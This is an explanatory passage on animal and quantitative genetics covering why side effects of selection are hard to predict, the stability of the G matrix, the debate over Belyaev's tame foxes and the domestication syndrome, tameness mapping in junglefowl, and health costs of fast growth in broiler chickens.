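Side effects can also depend on the direction of selection. In the 1957 bristle experiment on fruit flies, by Clayton, Knight, Morris and Robertson, selection for more bristles had a side effect and selection for fewer did not. Bohren and colleagues suggested that the alleles that increase both bristle numbers were rare at the start. If such an allele has a frequency of 0.1, it contributes 0.18 to the covariance. Selection for more bristles might raise its frequency to 0.2 and its contribution to 0.32. Selection for fewer might lower its frequency to 0.05 and its contribution to about 0.10, leaving little variation to cause a side effect.

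### Why side effects are harder to forecast than direct responses

As selection changes allele frequencies, forecasts of the selected trait also become less accurate, but usually more slowly than forecasts of side effects. The genetic variance of a trait is a sum of positive contributions from all the loci that affect it, so a fall at one locus can offset a rise at another. The genetic covariance between two traits comes only from the loci that affect both. These contributions are fewer, or a mixture of positive and negative, so a small change in them can have a large effect on the total.

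If the weight locus in the hens has an allele frequency of 0.5, it contributes 0.5 to the genetic variance of weight. The joint and trade-off loci contribute 0.32 each at the start, for a total of 1.14. After selection for egg number has moved their frequencies to 0.3 and 0.1, they contribute 0.42 and 0.18, for a total of 1.10. These changes in frequency reduce the variance by less than 4% but raise the covariance from zero to 0.24. A breeder who checked only the heritability of weight might conclude that the old estimates were still good.

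A model with four loci exaggerates the speed of these changes. Real traits usually depend on many more loci, so selection changes the frequency of each allele more slowly, which delays the problem but does not prevent it. Bohren and colleagues estimated that with *n* loci of each kind, the early difference between selecting on one trait and selecting on the other shrinks to between 1/√*n* and 1/*n* of its size in the original model. With 100 loci of each kind, that is between a tenth and a hundredth.

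Falconer's forecasts failed after four generations, which is quick if growth depends on hundreds of loci with small effects. Perhaps a few alleles had large effects, but chance or the deteriorating diet could also have contributed. Bohren and colleagues showed that changes in allele frequency can produce this kind of failure, but not that they caused it in Falconer's mice.

The animal geneticist L. N. Hazel pointed out another difficulty, which arises when breeders select for two desirable traits together. Selection most strongly favors alleles that improve both traits, so these tend to replace their alternatives first. The remaining variation then comes increasingly from loci where an allele that improves one trait worsens the other. As a result, the genetic correlation falls and the traits become harder to improve together. Bohren and colleagues cite an experiment with chickens that gave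 some support to this prediction, but they add that the correlation may rise for a while first if the alleles that improve both traits start out rare.

### Chance and the choice of founders

Like selection, genetic drift changes allele frequencies. Drift is the suspected cause of the erratic bristle results, and it affects covariances more easily than variances. Falconer noted that direct responses in related fruit-fly experiments had been uniform across replicates for about ten generations. He thought a single line might therefore be enough to study a direct response, but he had less confidence in his own results for correlated responses.

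In *Selection on Copulation Duration in Drosophila melanogaster* (1991), Gromko, Briot and colleagues selected fruit flies for how long they mated. They too found that the direct response was predictable but the correlated responses were not. In a 1995 paper, Gromko attributed this kind of unpredictability to an interaction between pleiotropy and sampling, meaning the role of chance in which alleles a small group of parents carries.

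Suppose a breeder starts several lines of chickens from the same large flock, with ten founders for each line. The founders of each line carry 20 copies of each locus. If an allele has a frequency of 0.2 in the flock, they will carry four copies of it on average, but about one line in five will get six or more, and about one in five will get two or fewer.

Suppose one line starts with six copies of the weight-raising allele at the joint locus and two at the trade-off locus, and a second line starts with two and six. The genetic covariance is 0.24 in the first line and −0.24 in the second. The genetic variance of weight is 1.10 in both, assuming the allele frequency at the weight locus is still 0.5. When the breeder selects for weight, both lines gain weight at the same rate in the first generation, but egg number rises in the first line and falls in the second, by about a fifth of a unit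 for each unit of weight gained. To a breeder who kept only one of these lines, its side effect would look like a general fact about hens.

Chance keeps changing allele frequencies after the founding, because every generation comes from a limited number of parents. These changes matter less when the genetic correlation between two traits is close to 1 or −1, because nearly all the genetic variation then affects both traits in a consistent way. If an allele becomes more common by chance, the two traits tend to change together. This may be part of why Reeve and Robertson's forecasts for wing and thorax length did well, while the forecasts for bristles, which had a lower correlation, did not.

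New mutations also create differences between lines. *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation* reports an experiment with evolving yeast populations that tested how adapting to one environment affected growth in others. These side effects varied a surprising amount between replicate populations, and the variation increased over time. Replicates started from identical stock can therefore still develop different side effects.

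### The dispute over the G matrix

Forecasts of many traits at once face the same problem, because the G matrix may change over time. Lande's equation predicts one generation of change. To use it for 50 generations, a forecaster has to know G in each of them, but usually has only one estimate, from the start. Evolutionary biologists also face this problem when they try to infer past selection from the differences between living species.

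Lande's models assumed that G was constant. In 1988 Michael Turelli argued that nothing guarantees the conditions that would favour constancy, including steady patterns of selection and new mutations. In *Stability of the G-Matrix in a Population Experiencing Pleiotropic Mutation* (2003), Jones, Arnold and Bürger thought it more useful to ask how much G changes and under what conditions. They wrote that some biologists had considered the matter settled once it was clear that G could not be literally constant. Comparisons of living populations had often shown similar matrices within a species and different ones between species and genera.

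The simulated populations had two traits that depended on the same 50 loci. Selection favoured intermediate values of both traits. Each population evolved for 10,000 generations to settle, and its G matrix was then recorded every generation for at least 2,000 more.

The results are easiest to picture on a plot where each animal is a point, positioned by its breeding values for the two traits. The points form a rough ellipse, and G describes its size, shape and orientation. A long, narrow, tilted ellipse means the traits have a strong genetic correlation. A population evolves most easily along the ellipse's long axis, because genetic variation is greatest in that direction.

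The ellipse's orientation was very unstable in some simulations and almost fixed in others. Jones and colleagues varied whether new mutations tended to change both traits in the same direction (correlated mutations) and whether selection favoured matching values of the two traits (correlated selection), as it might favour left and right wings of equal length. In populations with an effective size of 342, the long axis turned by an average of 9.1 degrees per generation with neither influence, but by only 0.7 degrees with strong forms of both. Correlated mutations stabilised the orientation more than correlated selection did. The ellipse's size fluctuated by 5% to 7% per generation in all these small populations, and only a larger population made it much steadier.

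The unstable matrices may affect long-term forecasts less than these numbers suggest. An ellipse that turns easily tends to be fairly round, so its orientation has little influence on how the population evolves. On average, though, the long axis still had about 1.6 times the genetic variance of the short one, which can produce a genetic correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, depending on the ellipse's tilt. That correlation is small, but a forecast based on a measured correlation of zero would miss it.

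Breeders usually push a trait in one direction, while these simulations held both traits near an intermediate value. *The Mutation Matrix and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Jones, Arnold and Bürger, 2007) summarises later simulations in which the favoured values kept moving. The orientation of G became more stable if the population evolved along G's long axis, and less stable if it evolved across it. *The effects of stochastic and episodic movement of the optimum* (Jones, Bürger and colleagues, 2012) found that G tends to turn towards the direction in which selection moves the population. The 2007 simulations also let the pattern of mutation evolve, which usually made G more stable. Models with a fixed pattern of mutation may therefore overestimate how much G changes.

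Even a good estimate of the G matrix may not be enough for a long forecast, because it does not show whether the variation comes from common alleles or rare ones. In *Predicting long-term response to selection*, Reeve (2000) simulated three genetically correlated traits, moved the favoured value of one of them by 10 phenotypic standard deviations, and compared the populations' evolution with forecasts based only on the initial G matrix. The forecasts were never off by more than 0.3 standard deviations when each locus had many alleles with normally distributed effects, but they were off by as much as 3.7 when most of the variation came from rare alleles with large effects. Selection made these rare alleles common, which increased the genetic variance of the selected trait about sixfold, so both the direct and the correlated responses were faster than predicted.

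### Tests in living populations

Experiments with real organisms have found that G can change substantially within relatively few generations. Peer Community in Evolutionary Biology, which reviews scientific papers, describes a study of movement in laboratory nematodes. The traits' averages stayed the same over 100 generations, but G lost variation and changed orientation, consistent with a model of genetic drift. A breeder watching only the averages would have seen no sign that forecasts based on the old matrix were out of date. *Rapid Divergence of Genetic Variance‐Covariance Matrix within a Natural Population* also reports rapid change, caused by both selection and drift, in a nematode that reproduces without sex. The paper suggests this may be typical of asexual species, so the result may not apply to livestock.

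Forecasts can fail because the environment changes between generations, as well as because G changes. Van Dooren, Allen and Beldade, in *Predicting and Analyzing the Response to Selection on Correlated Characters*, selected butterflies for ten generations on the size or colour of two sets of wing eyespots. They selected both sets in the same direction in some lines and in opposite directions in others. Environmental changes between generations significantly affected the eyespots, and allowing for these changes improved the forecasts considerably. G also changed in the experiment on size, though generally not in the way one would expect from the breeder's equation.

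Other research has found that parts of G can last for a very long time. In 2026, *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* compared the matrices for wing shape in fruit flies and in sepsids, a family of small flies that split from the fruit fly lineage about 64 million years ago. The matrices were substantially aligned. Mutations may have continued to affect wings in the same way, or steady selection may have kept G similar while the pattern of mutation changed.

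Another explanation involves how bodies develop. *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution*, also from 2026, argues that if a wing keeps developing in the same way, different mutations will tend to change its shape in the same few directions. G can then keep its orientation even as the alleles behind it change. *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation* (2025) found that variation arising during development resembled the variation in G but did not constrain rapid evolution. Even a stable pattern of this kind may therefore be a poor guide to the direction in which a population will evolve.

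The fly and nematode results are compatible. Jones and colleagues expected G to be very stable for some groups of traits and unstable for others over the same period. Small laboratory populations are also more exposed to drift. Two matrices can have similar main axes while some of their covariances differ, which matters to a breeder worried about one particular side effect.

When selection acts on several traits, forecasts can be wrong even about the selected trait. In *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, Roff (2025) let female crickets in some lines mate with males they preferred and gave females in other lines randomly chosen males. The females' preferences put strong direct selection on the time males spent calling, which Roff expected to increase. Calling time did not change, but the song's volume, chirp rate and several other features did. Volume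 changed even though its apparent influence on the females came from its correlation with calling time and chirp rate.

It is often hard to tell how badly a forecast has failed because comparisons between forecasts and results often lack estimates of uncertainty. *Quantitative assessment of observed versus predicted responses to selection* (2021) makes this point and provides equations that combine the uncertainty in the genetic estimates with the effects of sampling during selection. A response that looks very different from the forecast may be within the range that chance would produce.

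Bohren and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts would need new genetic estimates in every generation. These estimates would catch large changes, but each has its own error. With the standard error of 0.2 from the earlier hen example, a breeder could not reliably tell whether a genetic correlation had moved from −0.4 to −0.2 or stayed the same.

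## Foxes bred for tameness: which changes were side effects

The best-known side effects of selective breeding come from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. He bred silver foxes for tameness, and his team reported that spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and a longer breeding season appeared along with the friendlier behaviour. Some of these traits may have spread through genetic drift, which can change a small population, or may already have been present in the founding stock, although many scientists concluded that they all followed from selection for tameness.

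### Belyaev's experiment

Darwin noticed that domestic mammals of many species share features that their wild relatives lack, such as patchy coats and drooping ears. Biologists now call these features the domestication syndrome. Belyaev wanted to test whether people could have produced it just by breeding from the tamest animals. In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Lyudmila Trut writes that the team particularly hoped to learn how wolves became dogs. Trut worked on the experiment for most of her life and counted 58 generations of selection by early 2017.

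*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, from Soviet fur farms. A researcher put a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from the foxes that responded with the least fear. *The Silver Fox Domestication Experiment* (2019) says that roughly the calmest 10% of each generation became parents, which is a selection intensity of about 1.75.

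Within ten generations, some foxes craved human attention. Some had white patches, ears that stayed floppy or tails that curled upwards, and some came into season outside the usual few weeks of winter. The team later described shorter and wider faces.

Belyaev thought that selection on behaviour had disturbed the regulation of several connected body systems. As Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014) summarise his argument in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, lower stress changed the foxes' hormones, the hormones changed which genes were active, and these changes eventually became hereditary. Trut and her colleagues later proposed that a single network of genes controls all the traits in the syndrome. Wilkins and his co-authors doubted this because the network would have to be larger than any biologists had described, and mutations in its top-level genes would probably do far more damage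 than the foxes showed.

### The neural crest hypothesis

Wilkins and his co-authors looked for the common cause in the embryo. Early in development, a vertebrate embryo forms a tube that will become the brain and spinal cord. The cells along the tube's upper edge are the neural crest. They multiply, leave the tube and migrate through the body, where they form many tissues, including the pigment cells of the skin and fur, much of the skull and jaws, the cells that build most of each tooth, and some of the cartilage in the ears.

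Neural crest cells also form the inner part of the adrenal glands, which releases adrenaline when an animal is frightened. A fox with smaller or less active adrenals should react less strongly to a hand in its cage. Ordinary fox kits explore without much fear for about six weeks, until their stress system, which includes the adrenals, matures and they start avoiding strangers. In the tame foxes this period lasts three to four months, which gives them more time to get used to people.

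Suppose some foxes carry alleles that slightly reduce the supply of neural crest cells. The embryo might form fewer of them, or they might migrate less well or divide less often on arrival. These foxes tend to be calmer, so the breeder keeps them without knowing anything about their embryos. Fewer pigment cells also reach the parts of the body furthest from where they started, such as the paws, the belly and the tip of the tail, so the fur there grows white. The ears droop because they have less cartilage, and the snout is shorter because there are fewer cells to form the jaws.

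This hypothesis involves pleiotropy, since each of these alleles would affect both fear and coat color. Wilkins and colleagues expect dozens of genes to be involved, each with a small effect. That would help explain why tameness responded to selection so quickly and why white patches vary so much from fox to fox.

Studies of mutations support parts of this account. Waardenburg syndrome, often caused by mutations in the gene *PAX3*, can produce a white forelock, deafness and an unusually shaped face, all of which fit a disturbance of the neural crest. One *Pax3* mutation gives mice of a standard laboratory strain a white patch on the belly. When researchers crossed these mice with another mouse species and then back to the original strain, the same mutation produced a wide range of coat patterns and sometimes a shorter muzzle. A single allele can therefore alter both coat and face, and the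 size of the effect depends on alleles at other loci.

The link between neural crest cells and tameness is weaker. After 45 generations, the tame foxes had a fifth to a third as much of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood as unselected foxes. But cortisol comes from the outer part of the adrenal glands, which does not develop from neural crest cells. Wilkins and colleagues argue that the neural crest influences this part indirectly. That is plausible, but it adds a step to the explanation.

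Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) argue in *The neural crest cell hypothesis* that the hypothesis needs particular alleles that differ between animals, that selection for tameness made more common, and that change several traits at once. Showing that a gene has many functions is not enough, because many genes active in the neural crest also do other things. An allele of such a gene might alter its activity only in pigment cells that have already reached the skin, and so affect the coat but not behaviour.

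### The fur farms of Prince Edward Island

Belyaev correctly said that his founding foxes came from fur farms. Lord and colleagues traced their ancestry to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes for more than 70 years before the experiment began. Wilkins and colleagues described the founding foxes as effectively wild, from farms where nobody had tried to domesticate them. Belyaev had encouraged this misunderstanding by calling the unselected foxes "wild controls".

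Fur traders in the nineteenth century repeatedly tried and failed to breed foxes. Most would not mate in captivity, and females often ate their young. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton succeeded by giving the foxes large enclosures with hollow logs for dens, and in 1887 they opened a farm on Prince Edward Island with two breeding pairs. Dalton bred for jet-black fur, while Oulton preferred white bars on the longer hairs. There is no record that either man selected for friendliness, but fox experts of the time thought docile animals bred better. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur industry, holding one of the island's foxes in his arms.

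In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs of foxes to start a fur industry in Russia. Researchers later examined mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, in 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment. All of it matched the DNA of Canadian foxes, mostly eastern ones.

Because of this history, alleles for tameness were probably already common, which makes the speed of the behavioural change less surprising. Belyaev tried to start a similar experiment with river otters that were not used to people, but few of them bred and he gave up.

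Several of the supposed side effects also appeared in foxes on the island. Farmers there deliberately bred foxes with white spots, and they occasionally saw floppy ears in adults. On one farm in 1913, the breeding season ran from 12 March to 4 June, although wild foxes normally breed for about a week. Farmers also noticed that crossing two white-marked foxes sometimes produced young that held their heads askew, which Belyaev later observed in his own population. The same alleles may have caused this in both populations.

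Selection for tameness therefore did not create the spotted coat. It could still have made spots more common, though.

### Onset, frequency and association

Lord and colleagues proposed three tests that a trait should pass before anyone attributes it to selection for tameness. The trait should appear, or at least become much more common, when the selection begins (onset). It should be significantly more common in the selected population than in the unselected one (frequency). Tamer animals within the selected population should be more likely to have it (association).

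They compiled the published figures for the foxes:

| Trait | Present on Prince Edward Island | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | Yes | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | Unknown | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | Yes | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | Yes | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears feature in almost every popular account, but they were very rare. They appeared in about 23 of every 10,000 selected foxes and 17 of every 10,000 unselected ones, and in many of these foxes the ears probably stood up later. Reports of shorter snouts and wider skulls gave no frequencies, and measurements of skull shape did not distinguish the selected foxes from the others.

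White spotting and curled tails differ much more between the two populations. The original reports included no test of statistical significance, but with so many foxes, a gap of 12% to 1% is unlikely to be sampling error. Drift is a more serious problem, and counting more foxes does not solve it. All the selected foxes descend from the same small group of parents, so even thousands of them are a single line, and there are no replicate lines like Falconer's to compare it with.

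If one of the calmest founding vixens happened to carry an allele for white spots, Belyaev would have kept many of her descendants because they were calm, and the spots would have spread with them. If the calmest vixen had been plain black, spots might have become rarer. The foxes' ancestors had gone through at least three bottlenecks: the first island farms, the shipment to Russia and Belyaev's choice of founders.

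Testing whether a trait is associated with tameness within the selected population would help show whether it was a side effect, but Lord and colleagues found no such data from the foxes for any trait in the table. Researchers have crossed foxes to locate the genes for tame behaviour, but they did not test whether white spotting is associated with it. A similar cross in rats selected for tameness showed that white spotting and reduced fear were not inherited together. This is evidence against one allele causing both in those rats, though foxes could differ.

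Bias may also have affected which foxes were bred. Belyaev designed the experiment to look for the traits on Darwin's list, and the handlers could see which foxes had spots or a curly tail. If these foxes looked more like dogs, the handlers may have judged them a little tamer or been more inclined to breed from them, in which case they were not selecting for tameness alone.

The curled tails may be part of the tame behaviour. Foxes normally let their tails hang and raise them when excited, so a fox that is excited to see people will often have its tail up. About one selected fox in ten carried its tail this way, but that doesn't show that the tail's shape had changed.

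In the selected population, 16% of foxes had a longer breeding season, although no female raised two litters in a year and no pups survived from matings outside the normal season. Chronic stress suppresses reproduction in captive animals, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. An early report from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that a fox that became more fearful with age stopped doing so. Lord and colleagues therefore suggest that the longer season may follow directly from reduced fear, so they do not count it as a separate trait of the syndrome. For a breeder it would still be a side effect, because nobody selected for it, and it is probably the best-supported side effect in the fox experiment. The selected foxes also matured sexually about a month earlier, which no one had described on the island farms.

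### The dispute over the syndrome

Critics, including Trut and her colleagues, responded quickly to Lord and colleagues' evaluation of the domestication syndrome. Zeder argued in *Straw Foxes* (2020) that the evaluation was inadequate. In *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), Lord and her co-authors called the syndrome an attractive hypothesis that needed evidence.

Wright, Henriksen and Johnsson (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' history. But they thought the three tests were too strict and excluded features that nearly all domestic animals share. They defended a smaller syndrome centred on changes in behaviour, body size, brain and colour. Like Lord's group, they saw little evidence that pleiotropy causes the syndrome.

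Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Wright and colleagues define the syndrome by how domestic animals look and behave. Lord and colleagues include a trait only if selection for tameness changed it, through pleiotropy or linkage. All domestic animals could share a trait for reasons unrelated to tameness, for example because farmers everywhere liked unusual coats. The second definition is the one that matters for predicting side effects.

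The longer list of traits is hard to defend under either definition. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on the syndrome in animals and found that no trait appeared in all of them. Coat colour, the most common, appeared in eight. Sánchez-Villagra, Geiger and Schneider had already concluded in *The taming of the neural crest* (2016) that the features are not universal among domestic mammals, although they thought the neural crest could explain some of the patterns.

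The smaller core has problems too, as Lord, Larson and Karlsson argued in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020). Showing that domestication shrinks brains requires comparing domestic animals with their wild ancestors, which no longer exist. Researchers have used living wild relatives instead, and some were poor choices. One study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which genetic evidence suggests descend from early domestic horses. Another compared alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Populations separated for thousands of years will differ in some ways even without domestication, and hardly anyone has worked out how much difference to expect.

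A brain can also become smaller relative to the body because the body grew. White Leghorn chickens have heavier brains than red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, but their bodies are so much larger that the ratio of brain to body is lower. When researchers crossed the two, they found that different loci affected brain size and body weight. Breeding for bigger birds could therefore lower the ratio without any selection for tameness. In the foxes, Wilkins and colleagues report that total brain size fell by only 2%.

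### New tests of the neural crest hypothesis

Two studies from 2025 tested whether structures that depend on neural crest cells are smaller in animals that live with people. In *The domestication of the wolf larynx*, Hansen, Grunstra and colleagues (2025) chose the voice box because neural crest cells form the vocal folds and the large cartilage in front of them. They measured scans from seven wolves, 13 dogs with normal skulls and eight short-faced dogs, which they grouped separately because recent breeding for flat faces has deformed their airways.

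The normal dogs had larynges about 8% smaller than the wolves', and their vocal folds were shorter even relative to the size of the larynx. Hansen and colleagues regard this as support for the hypothesis. But the sample included breeds that are much smaller than wolves, such as border collies, and the statistical model did not adjust for body size. Researchers also scanned four of the larynges, all from wolves, outside the body, and this type of scan was associated with longer vocal folds. As with brain size, comparing modern dogs with modern wolves doesn't show when the difference arose or whether tameness had anything to do with it.

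Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues avoided the problem of old breeds in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (2025) by studying raccoons, which nobody has domesticated. They reasoned that raccoons in cities do better if they are less afraid of people, so natural selection there should resemble the first stage of domestication. If the neural crest hypothesis is right, city raccoons should have shorter snouts.

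The team began with 105,722 raccoon photographs that members of the public uploaded to the website iNaturalist. They kept one picture per contributor to avoid counting the same raccoon repeatedly, then kept only clear profiles, which left 249 pictures. Because the photographs had no scale, the team measured the snout as a fraction of the distance from nose to ear. In the 172 pictures from 2020 to 2024, snouts were 3.56% shorter in urban counties than in rural ones.

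This effect is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Snouts were also shorter in warmer climates. The classification by county is crude, since a raccoon in a metropolitan county may live in woodland. Agreement between the people taking the measurements was only moderate. More importantly, nobody measured how tame the raccoons were or tested whether the difference was genetic. City raccoons eat different food, for instance, which could affect how their jaws grow. The result is consistent with the hypothesis and with several others.

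Genetic studies of dogs come closer to identifying the alleles involved. Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues (2025), in *WBSCR Locus*, review evidence that DNA insertions in one chromosome region are associated with how much attention dogs pay to people. Some of these insertions appear to change the activity of several genes in the region, including *BAZ1B*, which neural crest cells need to migrate correctly.

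One insertion might therefore make a dog more sociable and also alter its neural crest, as the hypothesis requires. So far, though, researchers have linked the insertion only to behaviour. To confirm pleiotropy, they would have to show that the same insertion also changes a dog's coat, ears or face. People who lack one copy of about 25 genes in the corresponding human region are often extremely sociable and have distinctive faces, but different missing genes could cause these traits.

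*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) instead attributes the syndrome to the ways domestication changes reproduction. As Shepelev and colleagues summarise the idea, domestic males have less chance to compete for mates, only a few of them breed, and people favour the most productive females. If this is correct, an experiment that selected only for tameness would leave out part of the cause.

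### Fear and the brain in junglefowl

*Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* (Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative recent experiment, which used lines of red junglefowl that researchers had selected for high or low fear of humans over eight generations. The founders came from two zoo populations, which the researchers had first interbred to increase genetic variation. Like the foxes, these founders were probably already somewhat used to people.

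The test was more standardised than putting a hand in a cage. At 12 weeks old, each bird stood alone in a dark arena three metres long while a person waited motionless at one end. When the lights came on, the person rated the bird's fear from 1 to 5 every ten seconds for three minutes, moving closer after each minute, and finally tried to touch it. The bird's overall score was the average of its ratings.

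An earlier study of these lines found that the low-fear birds had smaller brains relative to their bodies and a larger cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Drift could have caused these differences, so to check, the researchers took four birds from each line, crossed them and let their descendants breed at random for two more generations.

Such a population is called an intercross, and it can be used to test whether traits are inherited together. If the low-fear line had acquired larger combs by chance, large combs should turn up about as often in fearful grandchildren of the cross as in calm ones, because the grandchildren carry a mix of chromosomes from both lines. Two traits should stay associated only if the same alleles affect both or if their loci lie close together on a chromosome.

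Guerrero-Bosagna and colleagues then searched the genome for loci where genetic differences were associated with differences in fear of humans or in the weight of parts of the brain. They found 14 loci for fear, though only two met their stricter standard of evidence. In eight parts of the genome, a fear locus lay near one or more brain loci. Of the 20 brain loci found in the earlier cross between junglefowl and White Leghorns, 13 overlapped with the clusters in the new cross, so selection for tameness may have acted on some of the regions that changed when people domesticated chickens.

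The measurements of individual birds show a weaker link between brain size and behaviour than the map does. The cerebellum was the only part of the brain whose size correlated with behaviour. Its one statistically significant correlation was with how chicks reacted to flashes of light, which accounted for 3% of the variation. Brain size did not predict fear of humans. Loci that affect both brain size and behaviour could still exist if their effects were small or partly cancelled out, but a breeder who selected calm birds from this population could not expect much change in the brain.

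The experiment also cannot distinguish pleiotropy from linkage. The researchers treated two loci as overlapping if they lay within about 2 million DNA letters of each other, a distance that can contain dozens of genes. In chickens, loci that far apart recombine in roughly 5.7% of eggs and sperm. The lines' chromosomes had gone through only two rounds of recombination with each other by the last generation of the intercross, which would leave 89% (0.943²) of the original association, nearly as much as pleiotropy would.

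Breeding for more generations would help separate linked loci. It would take about 12 generations to halve the association between loci 2 million letters apart, but about 120 for loci 200,000 letters apart. Johnsson and colleagues report that, in earlier chicken crosses, loci that seemed to affect several domestication traits often turned out to be separate neighbours once researchers had bred the birds for longer. Guerrero‐Bosagna and colleagues suspect that domestication mostly involves such clusters, perhaps with a few pleiotropic loci at their centre. If so, breeders could eventually select for tameness without many of its side effects.

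## Fast growth in meat chickens and its costs

Breeders have transformed the broiler, the chicken raised for meat, within a few decades. Researchers can measure the change because some old strains survive, including two at the University of Alberta, one unselected since 1957 and the other since 1978. A team there raised 180 chicks of each alongside 180 chicks from the 2005 version of Ross 308, a commercial strain. All three strains lived in the same kind of pen and ate the same modern feed for eight weeks, so most of the difference between them had to be genetic.

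In the fourth week, the 2005 birds gained 82 grams a day, over five times the 15 grams gained by the 1957 birds. Over the first four weeks, the 2005 birds used 1.5 grams of feed for each gram they gained, compared with 3.1 for the 1957 birds, although part of that gap arose because the 1957 birds wasted feed. The main breast muscle was about 80% heavier relative to body size in the 2005 birds.

The old strains serve as controls, as Falconer's control lines did. There is only one strain for each date, so drift could explain a small difference, but these differences are far too big for that. At six weeks the 1957 birds weighed 586 grams, about 45 grams less than the same strain had weighed in 1959, while the 2005 birds weighed about 2.8 kilograms.

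### Competition for the body's resources

Growth uses energy, protein and oxygen that an animal could otherwise use elsewhere. In *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) gathered more than 100 references on such effects in broilers, pigs and dairy cattle, and proposed that competition for these resources explains them. This explanation fits with pleiotropy, because an allele that sends more nutrients to the muscles also affects every organ that then gets less.

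The argument depends on the fact that the resources different functions use add up to a total, while the components of reproductive success multiply. Suppose a sow has 10 units of energy to divide between the number of litters she has and the size of each litter, and one unit is enough for either one litter or one more piglet in every litter. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25 piglets. If a breeder selects for litters of eight, the sow has enough energy left for only two litters, or 16 piglets.

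Natural selection should therefore favour a balance, and a breeder who pushes one trait upsets it. Farm life delays the problem because an animal with food and shelter has energy to spare that it would otherwise use to forage and escape predators. Once selection has used up this surplus, Rauw and colleagues expect further gains to take resources first from traits outside the breeding goal. The animal may still look healthy, but it has less in reserve to cope with an infection or a heatwave. Side effects should therefore get worse as selection continues and show most clearly in hard conditions.

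In turkeys that researchers had selected for weight at 16 weeks, an outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas killed 11.8% of the birds, compared with 1.6% of an unselected control line. When the researchers infected both lines with another bacterium, 72.1% of the heavy line and 43.6% of the controls died.

The evidence from dairy cows is more mixed. Early in lactation, a high-yielding cow puts more energy into milk than she gets from her feed, so she draws on her body fat. In one 20-year selection experiment, high-yielding cows took 217 days to conceive again after calving, compared with 74 for the controls, but this comparison involved only about 20 cows. Another experiment, with 625 cows, found no significant difference between selected and control cows in how this interval changed over the years.

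The theory can't be used to predict which function will lose resources, how much it will lose or when. It is also compatible with opposite results, because two traits that compete for resources can still be positively correlated, as height and flower size are in *Brassica*. Rauw and colleagues called for research on the quantities involved. They suggested measuring residual feed intake, the feed an animal eats beyond what its maintenance and production account for, to estimate the resources it has left for other functions.

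Some chickens also do not show a simple trade-off between growth and reproduction. In *Selection for body weight in chickens*, Jambui found that selection for high body weight reduced egg production, as the theory would suggest, but selection for low body weight reduced it too. Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects, so their long list cannot show how often selection for production had harmless or helpful effects.

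In broilers, the skeleton has to carry the muscle and the circulatory system has to supply it. These demands create more serious conflicts than competition for energy, which is often not the limiting resource.

### Legs

A broiler gains weight faster than its bones, cartilage and tendons can mature. Its large breast also moves its centre of gravity forward, which changes how it walks and puts more load on its joints.

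One common result is tibial dyschondroplasia, in which part of the cartilage at the top of the shin bone never hardens. A leg bone lengthens at its growth plate, where cartilage forms and then normally hardens as blood vessels and minerals enter it. When this fails, the bone can bend or twist. Rauw and colleagues report that 47.5% of commercial broilers from 1991 had this defect, compared with 1.2% of a 1957 strain. Another disorder begins with tiny fractures in the growing cartilage. Bacteria from the blood settle there and destroy the bone, so the infection a vet finds may have started with mechanical damage.

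Researchers usually measure the overall effect by watching birds walk. *Welfare of broilers on farm* describes the standard scale, which runs from 0 for a normal, agile bird to 5 for one that can't walk. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) reviews many comparisons of strains on this and similar scales. In one comparison, 27% to 39% of the birds in fast-growing strains were obviously lame, compared with 10% in a strain that grew about a quarter more slowly.

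Strains differ in many ways besides growth, so these comparisons can't show that growth itself causes the harm. Feeding experiments provide stronger evidence. When researchers slowed the growth of one commercial strain from 66 to 48 grams a day by feeding it less, the birds walked better, although their genes were the same. Another study compared 13 strains and distinguished the effect of growth rate from that of weight. Birds that reached 2.7 kilograms in 54 days walked worse than birds that took 81 days to reach the same weight.

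### Heart and lungs

A fast-growing broiler has a lot of muscle, which needs oxygen. If the bird's heart and lungs can't supply enough, the heart may begin to fail and fluid may collect in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. Vets once knew ascites as a disease of chickens at high altitude, where the air contains less oxygen, but from about 1980 they also found it in broilers at sea level. Rauw and colleagues suggest that fast growth causes the same shortage by raising the birds' demand for oxygen.

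Ascites causes an estimated 5% to 8% of broiler deaths, and up to 30% in flocks of heavy birds, according to Riber and Wurtz's review. Other broilers die suddenly, often with an abnormal heart rhythm. About 25 years ago, researchers estimated that 17% to 35% of fast-growing broilers had rhythm disturbances. When they cut the birds' feed to about 60% of what they would otherwise have eaten, the figure fell below 2%.

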